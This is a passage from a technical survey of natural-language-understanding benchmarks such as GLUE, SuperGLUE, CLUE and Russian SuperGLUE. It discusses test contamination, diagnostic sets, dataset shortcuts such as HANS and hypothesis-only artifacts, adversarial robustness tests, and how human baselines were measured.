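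Klu's *superglue eval*, a software vendor's glossary entry, describes the SuperGLUE leaderboard as still online in 2026 but adds that entries from leading models effectively stopped after 2022. This is weak evidence, and a site can display old rankings without accepting new entries. bgGLUE's instructions were online in February 2026. None of this confirms that a particular server would grade a submission today. Anyone with the data can run the skLEP and ltzGLUE tests without a server.

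### Test items in pretraining text

Submission limits do not prevent contamination, in which test items end up in a model's pretraining text. Developers collect more of this text from the web than anyone could read, so if a benchmark's questions and answers are on a public page, a later model may have been trained on them unintentionally.

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) proposes a 600-item test of translation into two Namibian languages, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. Teams may study 420 of the items while building their systems, and they promise not to look at the other 180, which provide the main score. The organisers will publish all 600 items with their translations, and they expect web crawlers to collect them and some future model to train on them. At launch, no system can have seen the items, because they will not have been public before. After that, the promise works only if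 teams know about it and keep it.

Hidden labels give stronger protection than a promise, since a crawler can collect GLUE's test sentences but not the four private answer keys. Development sets lack this protection. When OpenAI checked GPT-3's training text in 2020, it found 132 of the original Winograd pronoun puzzles, though in a different format from the one used for testing. GPT-3 did only 2.6% worse on the puzzles that were not flagged. SuperGLUE takes its training and development examples for the pronoun task from the same original puzzles, but its test examples come from fiction books and have private labels. Development scores on this task are therefore more open to contamination than test scores.

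For some tasks, a model can learn the answers from ordinary web text. One task in the Luxembourgish suite, ltzGLUE, is to decide whether a headline belongs to a news article from the broadcaster RTL's website. A model pretrained on the article was probably pretrained on its headline too, so hiding the label file would not help. Plum and colleagues consider it very likely that the large language models they tested had trained on some of the suite's RTL and Wikipedia text. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task itself, got an F1 of 88.9 on the headlines, while the best fine-tuned encoder got 85.6.

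The gap was much wider on the Luxembourgish translation of RTE, where GPT-5-mini scored 88.5 and the best encoder 52.8. Contamination may explain this, since the English originals date from competitions in the 2000s and have had many chances to enter large models' training data. But the encoders had only 1,876 training pairs, and a large model may also be better at inference. GPT-5-mini did far worse than the encoders on voice-assistant commands, another translated task, scoring 38.3 against 91.7 for the best of them. Plum and colleagues did not measure how much of the test data the models had seen. Testing the same models on newly written entailment pairs would help to separate memorization from inference ability.

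GLUE's QQP task also has some sentences that appear in both the training set and the development or test sets, according to one of the reports that Ecosyste.ms copies. A system may then do well partly because it was trained on some of the same questions. Hiding the labels on a server cannot prevent this.

### What hidden labels cost

A team that submits to GLUE learns how many mistakes its system made on a task but not which ones. To study the errors, it has to use the development set, where the system may perform quite differently. In WNLI, some sentences appear in both the training and development sets with opposite labels, so a system that memorises its training data gets them wrong on the development set. One of Wang and colleagues' jointly trained networks scored 9.9% there, when guessing would score about 50%. That score mostly reflects the repeated sentences, so it is a poor guide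 to improving the system.

Outsiders cannot check hidden labels for mistakes or reuse them. When Šuppa and colleagues translated RTE into Slovak, they did not have the English test labels, so they relabelled 1,660 of the 3,000 test examples by hand. Some of the English labels are probably in the old competition files, so hiding them made extra work for the team without fully preventing cheating.

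Submission limits also make large experiments impractical. Scoring all five runs of each of the seven fine-tuning methods that Belanec and colleagues compared would take one user of SuperGLUE's server nearly six months.

Many researchers therefore report scores on the development set. *EmbBERT* (2025), on a language model for devices with less than 2 MB of memory, uses GLUE's development sets as test sets because the official test labels are not public, and cites earlier work that did the same. This is reasonable for comparing models in the same paper, but if a team also uses the development set to choose its settings, the score will tend to be too high. On RTE, which has 277 development examples, three more correct answers raise accuracy by more than a percentage point. Readers also cannot safely compare development-set scores with leaderboard scores, although both may be labelled GLUE.

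If a server closes for good, new systems can no longer get scores on its private test sets, and the old results are much less useful for comparison. Its operators could then publish the labels. Future models might train on them, but researchers could still test models whose pretraining ended before the release.

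## Diagnostic sets and tests for shortcuts

GLUE's diagnostic set partly makes up for the hidden test labels by showing a team which kinds of reasoning its system gets wrong. Other researchers later built separate tests to check whether high-scoring systems had learned the tasks or only patterns in the datasets.

### GLUE's diagnostic set

Each diagnostic example is an inference pair of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues made small edits to sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers to produce pairs of nearly identical sentences. They labelled each pair twice, with each sentence serving once as the premise, which gave 1,100 examples. They also tagged the examples under four broad headings, which have more than 30 finer divisions in all: word meaning, sentence structure (who did what to whom), logic, and knowledge of the world.

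One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". Someone who has only seen hummingbirds in flight could truthfully say the longer sentence but not the shorter one, so the label is neutral when the longer sentence is the premise. When the shorter sentence is the premise, the label is entailment, because a person who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one not flying. A system that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and "neutral" otherwise, gets both directions wrong.

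The small edits leave few surface clues. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the hypotheses of large inference datasets, without the premises, and tested them on the diagnostic set. The classifiers got 32.7% and 36.4% of the labels right, about the same as guessing among three labels.

The labels are uneven (42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction), so a system could reach 42% accuracy by always answering "entailment". GLUE therefore scores the set with R₃, a three-label version of the Matthews correlation it uses for CoLA:

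R₃ = (c·s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²))

Here s is the number of examples and c is the number the system gets right. For each label k, tₖ is the number of examples whose correct label is k, and pₖ is the number of times the system answers k. The sums run over the three labels. The numerator measures how far the system beats chance, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

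Six language-processing researchers labelled 100 of the examples and averaged 0.80, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy for a system that uses the three labels in the right proportions. The best baseline in the GLUE paper scored 0.28, or about 53% on the same assumption. By mid-2019, the top systems had passed the human estimate on GLUE's main score, but the best diagnostic score was only 0.42, or about 62%.

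Some phenomena were much harder than others. The best 2018 baseline scored 0.85 on universal quantifiers, and Wang and colleagues suspected that noticing words such as "all" was often enough to answer correctly. The same baseline scored −0.26, worse than chance, on restrictivity, which concerns whether a modifier narrows down what a noun refers to.

Systems also did badly when negation reversed the usual direction of an inference. If a company has set a meeting time, it has considered the time. Negating both statements reverses the entailment. A company that has not considered the time has not set it, but a company that has not set the time may still have considered it. Several baselines had learned that dropping a word or choosing a broader one usually preserves the truth, and they applied this to negative sentences too. The SuperGLUE paper reports that a year of progress had helped with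 double negation, but that systems were still at or below chance on some other phenomena, including these reversed inferences.

Wang and colleagues warned against treating these figures as a measure of general ability. They had chosen the examples by hand to show particular phenomena, and there is no natural mix of inference examples for the set to represent. They advised using the set to compare systems, but not to compare a system's scores across categories. A system that scores 0.30 on word meaning and 0.23 on logic is not necessarily worse at logic, since the logic examples may be harder.

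### SuperGLUE's gender-bias test

SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set but merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, because it had dropped MultiNLI, the three-label task. Teams label the diagnostic pairs with the model they trained on RTE. People scored 0.77 on this version of the set and BERT scored 0.23. BERT's score rose to 0.38 when it was trained on MultiNLI before RTE, so a diagnostic score depends heavily on the inference data a system was trained on.

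Merging the labels also removes an ambiguity in the original set. The label for "the dog is brown" and "the animal is white" is contradiction if both sentences are about the same animal and neutral if they are not, as AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) explain in a survey of diagnostic sets. With only two labels, the answer is "not entailment" either way.

SuperGLUE added a second diagnostic set, Winogender, to detect gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns. Its examples come in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun in the premise. In an invented pair, one premise is "The engineer told the client that he would finish on Friday", the other has "she" instead of "he", and the hypothesis for both is "The engineer would finish on Friday". A system that accepts the hypothesis with "he" but rejects it with "she" has changed its answer because of the pronoun's gender. The gender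 parity score is the percentage of pairs for which a system gives the same answer both times.

A system that always gives the same answer has perfect parity. SuperGLUE's most-frequent-answer baseline scored 100 on parity and 50% on accuracy. BERT scored 97.8 on parity, but its accuracy was only 51.7%, barely better than guessing. People scored 99.3 on parity and 99.7% on accuracy. Wang and colleagues say that parity means nothing without high accuracy. Even with high accuracy, high parity shows only that the system passed this particular test, which does not cover gender-neutral "they".

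### Diagnostic sets in other suites

Xu and colleagues had linguists write a new diagnostic set for CLUE instead of translating GLUE's. It has 514 examples in nine categories, such as comparatives, negation and the time of an event. The best of three models trained on CLUE's inference task scored 78.2% on that task and 61.5% on the diagnostic set. All three models labelled "Ma Li is Li Qin's mother" as entailed by a sentence saying that Ma Li lived with her mother, Li Qin. The smallest category, double negation, has 24 examples, so one answer changes its score by about four points.

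AL Jallad and colleagues compared 21 language-understanding suites and marked five as having a diagnostic set: GLUE, CLUE, the Arabic suite ALUE, XTREME and XTREME's successor. ALUE's set has 1,147 pairs. XTREME and its successor rely on machine translations that XTREME's creators called noisy. The survey marks SuperGLUE as having no diagnostic set, although it has two, and omits the Russian and Portuguese suites, which have translated sets. Even with those corrections, most of the suites dropped this part of GLUE's design, including the Korean, Japanese and French ones.

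Suites that have a diagnostic set also categorize linguistic phenomena differently. Negation is a main category in CLUE but a subcategory of logic in GLUE and ALUE. AL Jallad and colleagues would like linguists to agree on a standard list of categories. Without one, "logic" scores are hard to compare across languages.

The Russian suite made its translated diagnostic set one of its nine scored tasks, so a ninth of the total comes from a set that GLUE's designers had deliberately kept out of the score. People scored 0.626 on the translated set, compared with 0.77 on the English version with the same two labels, and the suite's human average of 0.811 includes that result. Shavrina and Malykh similarly included SuperGLUE's diagnostic sets in their re-ranking.

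### Clues in the hypothesis

A diagnostic set tests a system on unusual examples, but it does not show whether a system can answer the ordinary test examples without the intended skill. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined SNLI and MultiNLI, which is GLUE's largest task.

For both datasets, paid workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock, that she was selling the sticks to support her family, and that she was not taking money for them. Workers could write hypotheses like these quickly by being vaguer than the premise for the true one, adding a reason for the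 possible one, and adding "not" for the false one.

These habits leave annotation artifacts in the data. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, where the same baseline gets about 35%. Length was also a clue to the label, since possible-but-uncertain hypotheses in SNLI tended to be longer. Some of the patterns may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines included "There are animals outdoors" as an example answer, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of true hypotheses.

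Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which the classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. On one MultiNLI test set, the strongest of the three inference systems they tested scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the artifacts.

The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. In the hard examples, the artifacts point to the wrong answer, so a system that used only the artifacts would get almost none of them right. This system got nearly two thirds right, so it was also using the premise. Some hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts. Still, a MultiNLI score clearly reflects both inference and guessing from the hypothesis, and GLUE's average includes that score.

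The problem remains when a language model writes the hypotheses instead of paid workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also predict the labels of model-written data from the hypotheses alone. A classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on another model's than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns that differ from those in SNLI.

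Other researchers try to fix the training instead of the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a classifier given only hypotheses to find examples with strong artifacts, and gives those examples less weight when training the main model. The classifier still relied mainly on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to predict contradiction. Removing the correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, but SNLI's test set has the same artifacts as its training set, so it is a poor test of the correction's benefit.

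### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for shortcuts that involve both the premise and the hypothesis. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The table lists three versions of this shortcut, from broadest to narrowest, with the number of MultiNLI training examples that each gets right and wrong.

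| Shortcut | What the model assumes | A pair it gets wrong | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence entails anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A sentence entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | A sentence entails any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

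A model that learns the lexical-overlap shortcut is right on almost nine in ten of the examples where the shortcut applies, so training does little to push it toward a better method.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. For each shortcut, half the examples are true entailments and half are not. They tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI. The models got nearly all the true entailments right, but most of their scores on the non-entailments were below 10%, where guessing gives 50%. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI but always wrongly predicted entailment for pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

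HANS is hard for untrained people too. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers got 76% right, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists got 97%. But the workers made about as many mistakes on entailments as on non-entailments, whereas the models made nearly all of theirs on non-entailments.

BERT's failure probably had more to do with its training data than with its design. In other research, BERT had done well on tests that require telling a verb's subject from its object, so it very likely had the grammatical knowledge. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples in HANS's style to MultiNLI's 393,000 and retrained the models. Nearly all of them did very well on HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed, at 84.4%. Accuracy on MultiNLI, GLUE's largest inference test, therefore barely differed between a model that ignored who did what to whom and one that did not.

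The retrained models may have partly memorised the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training data, BERT handled certain ones well, such as sentences beginning with "certainly" or "probably", but failed completely on others. After seeing many passive sentences labelled "not entailment", it rejected every passive pair that was a true entailment.

Chinese models may use the same shortcut. In one of CLUE's diagnostic examples, "Xiaohong is sad" and "Xiaohong is ugly" differ by one character in Chinese, because the words for "sad" and "ugly" share their first character. Two of the three models predicted that the first sentence entailed the second.

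### Simple rules on Russian SuperGLUE

HANS shows that models fail when a shortcut stops working. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021), Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues instead measured how well shortcuts alone would do on the ordinary test. As native speakers, they read through the data for patterns and turned them into rules. For example, when a yes-or-no question began with the Russian for "does it belong to", the answer in the validation data was always "no". They wrote such rules for most tasks, used the most common answer where no rule applied, and submitted the results to the leaderboard.

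The table compares the rules' scores with those from always giving the most common answer, the best model on each task in May 2021, and people. Scores are accuracies unless the table lists another metric.

| Task | Commonest answer | Rules | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic set (correlation) | 0.000 | 0.147 | 0.231 | 0.626 |
| Entailment, three labels | 0.484 | 0.438 | 0.546 | 0.702 |
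| Entailment, two labels | 0.513 | 0.549 | 0.871 | 0.920 |
| Cause and effect | 0.498 | 0.478 | 0.908 | 0.982 |
| Questions about a paragraph (F1) | 0.000 | 0.671 | 0.941 | 0.806 |
| Word senses | 0.587 | 0.595 | 0.729 | 0.805 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.840 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.503 | 0.642 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Missing names (F1) | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.920 | 0.930 |
| Overall | 0.374 | 0.468 | 0.679 | 0.811 |

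The overall score of 0.468 beat one Russian GPT-3 model and was close to another and to BERT. Iazykova and colleagues concluded that much of the performance on the leaderboard probably came from patterns like these, but they had no direct proof that the models used them.

The pronoun puzzles are the clearest case. In the test set, 67% of the answers are "false", and several models, including a multilingual T5, scored exactly what a model would get by always answering "false". The three models that gave a real mix of answers scored lower. The scores therefore don't show whether a model can interpret a pronoun.

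The evidence on the other tasks is weaker. The best models scored far higher than the rules on cause and effect, missing names and two-label entailment. More than half of the rules' overall lead over always giving the most common answer comes from the questions about a paragraph, where the most common answer is "false" and always giving it yields an F1 of zero. About 45% of the candidate answers are true, so always answering "true" would give an F1 of roughly 0.6, not far below the rules' 0.671. Iazykova and colleagues left for future work an item-by-item comparison of predictions, which would show whether the models and the rules get the same questions right. Publishing simple baselines next to the models' scores, as they asked the leaderboard to do, would have been enough to reveal the pronoun result.

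### AdvGLUE and GLUE-X

Two later benchmarks took GLUE's name to test robustness, meaning whether a system still gives the right answer when the text changes in ways that should not matter. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from GLUE's, introduced AdvGLUE, which was built by applying 14 methods of fooling a model to five GLUE tasks: film reviews, duplicate questions and three of the inference tasks.

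Adversarial GLUE changes words in some examples, for instance by adding typos ("fo01ish" for "foolish") or swapping in synonyms. In others, it rephrases the sentence or adds irrelevant text, such as a random web address. People wrote a third group of examples to be difficult. The benchmark includes examples with computer-generated changes to words or grammar only if they fooled three models (a BERT, a RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTas) and at least four of five people then agreed on the original label. The test set has 4,978 examples.

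Models train on GLUE's ordinary data and are scored with its metrics and unweighted average. The test set is private, as with GLUE, but teams upload the model instead of a file of predictions. These are the results for the large versions of six models.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
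| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |

Of the six models, ELECTRA ranked first on GLUE and fifth on AdvGLUE. The top five on GLUE were within three points of one another there but spread over 19 points on AdvGLUE, so their GLUE averages were a poor guide to how well they would handle altered text. Training methods designed for robustness helped only a little, and the best raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score from 50.2 to 53.7.

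Misspelling is only a small part of what makes AdvGLUE hard. The models did worst on many of its human-written examples. DeBERTa got about 75% right on examples with typos, but 23% on examples from ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers had tried to fool the strongest model available.

The *GLUE-X* (2022) leaderboard uses public datasets to test out-of-distribution generalization, which is how well a system does on data from a different source than its training data. GLUE already tested this to a small extent, because one of MNLI's two test sets uses genres missing from the training data.

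### When adversarial examples distort a test

A model may score low on adversarial data because the examples are wrong, not because it lacks the ability. Wang, Xu and colleagues rejected about 90% of the examples that their automatic methods produced, because the examples fooled only one model, changed too many words, altered the meaning or left the annotators in disagreement. They cite an earlier finding that more than a third of the sentences a method produces can have the wrong label. A model tested on unfiltered data would lose points for some correct answers.

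Filtering does not remove every problem. The annotators' accuracy on the final examples was between 85% and 92% on the five tasks, but this does not show that people generally find the examples easy. The measurement compares one annotator's answer with the majority answer of the same five people, on examples where at least four had agreed. An annotator chosen at random will therefore match the majority at least 80% of the time on average, however hard the examples are for other people.

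Keeping only the examples that fool BERT and RoBERTa also biases the test against those two models. BERT scored below random guessing on all five tasks, which is natural for a test made of its own errors. The examples do expose weaknesses that several models share, since Wang, Xu and colleagues used newly trained copies of the models for the final scores, and ELECTRA did worse than RoBERTa even though it had no part in the selection. But the selection still makes it hard to tell how much of the gap between BERT and DeBERTa reflects robustness.

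Gururangan and colleagues had raised a related objection in 2018 to making a cleaner dataset by deleting the easy examples. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn that pattern instead. Deletion can also remove examples that teach something true, such as that a dog is an animal. They preferred to balance the patterns across the labels. HANS does this for word overlap, since its hypotheses reuse the premise's words whether or not the premise entails them.

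Balanced examples can still be unrepresentative. HANS's sentences about doctors, actors and judges are good evidence of whether a model has a particular fault when word order decides the answer. They don't show how often such cases occur in ordinary text, so they reveal little about how many mistakes the fault will cause for someone using the model.

### Newer models

The HANS and AdvGLUE results above come from models released by 2021, nearly all of them trained on the relevant GLUE tasks, so they are weak evidence about the large language models of 2026. A model that gets its instructions in a prompt has not been trained specifically on MultiNLI, so it is less likely to use that dataset's shortcuts, and it would probably handle most of HANS's short sentences easily.

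Scoring a model on AdvGLUE's private test set requires submitting the model itself, which companies that sell access to a closed model are unlikely to do. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) therefore used AdvGLUE's public development set, which has only 121 examples for MNLI and 78 for duplicate questions, so a single answer on the duplicate questions changes the score by more than a percentage point.

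HANS has also been online, with its answers, since 2019, and that development set since 2021, so a high score from a current model could come partly from memorization. New pairs would need new templates as well as new words, because McCoy and colleagues found that a model could master some templates and still fail on others that looked similar.

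## Human baselines and the loss of headroom

Headroom is the gap between the best system's score and the highest score anyone could reasonably expect. Researchers usually estimate the highest expected score by giving people the same test. The 2018 GLUE paper did this only for the diagnostic set. A year later, systems had improved so much that GLUE's organisers needed a human score for the nine main tasks too.

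### People on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet* (the Muppets are BERT and similarly named models), hired workers through an online platform. For each task, a worker read short instructions and practised on 20 examples, with the option to click to see the right answers. Workers had to get at least 65% right to continue. Nangia and Bowman set this threshold low because the platform could not stop workers from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones.

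Qualified workers labelled 500 random test items per task, or nearly the whole test set for WNLI. Five people labelled each item, and the human answer was the majority label or, for the sentence-similarity task, the average of the five ratings.

The human average on GLUE was 87.1. The best system on 24 May 2019, a version of BERT trained on several tasks together, averaged 83.9. People beat it on six of the nine tasks, by as much as 30.8 points on the pronoun task, and lost on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. On QQP, the duplicate-question task, people got 80.4% right and BERT got 89.3%.

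Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative, and the QQP result shows why. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled question pairs, while the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write short instructions that matched the QQP labels. Expertise also mattered on CoLA, the grammar task, where doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 in an earlier study and the crowdworkers scored 66.4.

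On the items where all five workers agreed, people's average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This comparison favours people because it drops the items that workers were most likely to get wrong. But BERT improved too, so some of the dropped items were probably unclear or badly labelled.

A third comparison is closest to GLUE's original aim of a system that learns a task from few examples. BERT fine-tuned on at most 500 examples per task averaged 68.5, almost 19 points below people who had seen 20 examples.

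By early July 2019, the model XLNet had scored 88.4 on the full benchmark, 1.3 points above the human estimate. It beat people on four of the nine tasks. Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was "no longer a suitable metric" for measuring progress, although systems were still far from meeting its broader goals.

### People on SuperGLUE

For SuperGLUE, the same group measured human performance before release and used the results to choose tasks. On BoolQ, CB, COPA and the pronoun task, workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median could continue. Five of them then labelled each of 100 test items per task, or all 146 in the pronoun task. The human scores on the other four tasks came from earlier papers, including Nangia and Bowman's 93.6% for RTE.

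People averaged 89.8 on SuperGLUE. The best baseline, a BERT model with extra training on related datasets, averaged 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close.

Finding tasks with that much headroom had been difficult. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reports that SuperGLUE's organisers had to exclude the large majority of the proposed tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. The SuperGLUE paper also mentions licences and awkward formats as reasons for rejecting tasks, and people still outscored BERT on some of the rejected ones. On judging whether a search query is well formed, people scored 88.4% and BERT 82.3%, a smaller gap than the team would accept. On PAWS, a paraphrase task built by scrambling words, BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%. Wang and colleagues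 noted that the human scores depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried, so BERT's lead on PAWS does not prove that it recognised paraphrases better.

Google's T5 came within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE in 2019. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, reports that Google passed that score on 5 January 2021 with T5 + Meena, and that Microsoft's DeBERTa took first place a day later.

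| Date | Benchmark | Leading system | Score | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, at launch | GLUE | Recurrent network, joint training | 70.0 | None yet |
| May 2019 | GLUE | BERT, joint training | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | GLUE | XLNet | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| 2019, at launch | SuperGLUE | BERT, extra training | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| 2019 | SuperGLUE | T5 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| 5 January 2021 | SuperGLUE | T5 + Meena | 90.2 | 89.8 |
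| 6 January 2021 | SuperGLUE | DeBERTa, several models combined | 90.3 | 89.8 |

Microsoft called the result a milestone but wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration. In VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, Bowman said that SuperGLUE could measure only a little further progress and that no successor was coming soon. In his 2020 talk, he had already wondered whether researchers were getting better at building models faster than at building hard tests.

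### What "above human" meant

A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, 0.1 points above the human average. The human score on BoolQ comes from only 100 questions, so one more right answer would have raised it by a point and the average over eight tasks by an eighth of a point, enough to cancel the single model's lead. By a rough calculation, the choice of test items alone gives the human average a standard error of about half a point, so even the combined DeBERTa system, at 90.3, was only about one standard error ahead.

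As Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues pointed out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), systems had to answer every test item, while people usually answered a small sample. People saw 100 of 3,245 questions on BoolQ, 500 of 3,000 on RTE and 300 of 1,400 on the word-sense task. They answered the full test set on only three tasks. Most human scores are majority votes, but the word-sense score is the average of individual annotators' scores, which is usually lower.

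Pay also varied, with ReCoRD's workers earning about $3.60 an hour and those on SuperGLUE's new tasks earning $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay contributed to people's weaker scores. That is plausible, but nobody reran ReCoRD at a higher rate to test this.

By then, people had fallen to 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. Declerck and colleagues count ten SuperGLUE tests, including the two diagnostic sets, and find that at least one of the top five systems beat people on six. One of those six wins is doubtful. A system called Vega v2 scored 100 on gender parity but −0.4 on the broader diagnostic set. SuperGLUE's bag-of-words baseline has the same two scores, so Vega v2's entries for these tests were probably not serious attempts. Without that win, systems led on five of the eight scored tasks, and people led on COPA and the pronoun and word-sense tasks.

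Some of the labels are also wrong. One BoolQ passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the label for "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". MultiRC labels "Mass of the object" true and "The object's mass" false as answers to the same question. Declerck and colleagues picked these cases by hand from tasks on which people had scored suspiciously low. They did not estimate how common the errors are, so their examples cannot show how much higher people would have scored with correct labels.

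Declerck and colleagues' objection to one CB label is weaker. In the dialogue, a speaker says of some books, "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" CB labels this as contradicting "they've ever made a movie". Declerck and colleagues would call it neutral, because the speaker doesn't know. But under SuperGLUE's instructions, workers judged how certain the speaker was, and this speaker leans towards "no", so the disagreement is partly about what the task is.

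They also gave 25 people at a Danish conference six items from the word-sense task. One item pairs "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" with "A dedicated line". The official answer is that "line" has the same sense in both, but 14 of the 25 disagreed. Six items are too few to measure the dataset's quality, but they show why a score of 80% on this task may be close to the best people can do without a dictionary's list of senses.

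Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence of superhuman performance, but they said that without fair experiments they could not claim people were still better either.

### Learning the majority answer

Bowman and Dahl distinguish bad labels that come from carelessness, from unclear instructions, and from real disagreement. Their example of disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say it doesn't, but some pedants and officials have argued that it does.

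When people genuinely disagree about an answer, a model can outscore them without understanding anything they don't. A person answers with their own judgment, whereas a model can learn from thousands of training examples which answer annotators usually give. Suppose that on a fifth of a test's items 60% of people would say "no" and 40% "yes", that one annotator chose each label, and that everyone, including the model, gets the other items right. A model that always picks the more common answer matches the label on 60% of the disputed items, while a majority vote of five new people matches it on only about 54%. Over the whole test, the model scores 92.0% and people 90.7%.

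Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found 20% of the examples in several inference datasets to be significantly ambiguous. How much ambiguity affected scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE is unknown, but DeBERTa's lead over the human baseline was small enough for it to matter. Ambiguity cannot explain most of the progress, because the BERT baseline scored nearly 20 points below people on the same labels.

They suggest having several people label each item and piloting the instructions, which would remove most mistakes and unclear cases. For real disagreement, a benchmark can drop the disputed items, accept more than one answer, or ask models to predict the distribution of people's answers. The last option requires many more judgments per item.

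### How many test items are enough

Bowman and Dahl set four conditions for a good benchmark: it should really test the task, have reliable labels, have enough statistical power to detect differences that matter, and discourage socially biased models. Statistical power becomes harder to achieve as scores rise. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a system's errors, and so does raising it from 98.0% to 98.1%. But the second difference is ten times smaller in absolute terms, and Bowman and Dahl say detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as much test data.

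The hundredfold figure follows from a standard approximation for comparing two systems on the same items:

n ≈ 7.8 × q / d²

n is the number of test items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of d between two systems at the usual 5% significance level, and q is the share of items that exactly one of the two systems gets right. If q stays the same, detecting a difference one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many items.

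In practice q would usually shrink. Two systems at 98.0% and 98.1% make errors on at most 3.9% of the items between them, so q cannot exceed 3.9%. If q is 10% for the pair near 80% and 1% for the pair near 98%, the comparisons need about 7,800 and 78,000 items respectively. That is a tenfold increase, and a hundredfold increase looks like an upper limit.

SuperGLUE is too small to measure slight gains. Its CB task has 250 test items, so a gain from 98.0% to 98.1% would equal a quarter of one correct answer. Bowman wanted future benchmarks to have at least 100,000 items and labels reliable enough for people to score 99% or more.

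Large test sets are expensive to label. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even if labelling an item took only 45 seconds and workers earned $15 an hour. They point out that the field will rarely spend so much, and that when it does, the money will tend to go to languages and tasks that already have plenty of data. A harder test needs fewer items, but hard items with reliable labels are difficult to write.

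### Human scores in other suites

When CLUE, the Chinese suite, was released, humans averaged 85.09 on it and the best model averaged 74.90. Xu and colleagues took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers. For the other five, three annotators practised on 30 to 50 items, discussed their mistakes and then labelled 100 test items each. The table gives the accuracy of each annotator and of the majority vote.

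| Task | Three annotators | Their average | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 57, 66, 73 | 65.3 | 71.0 | 59.5 |
| App descriptions | 54, 80, 50 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 94, 97, 95 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 81.4 |
| Customer questions | 83, 81, 76 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| Paper keywords | 93, 80, 67 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

Using the annotators' average instead of the majority vote would lower the human score for CLUE to about 83.1 and put the best models ahead of humans on app descriptions and keywords. Human performance on app descriptions varied widely, with one annotator getting 80% right and another 50%.

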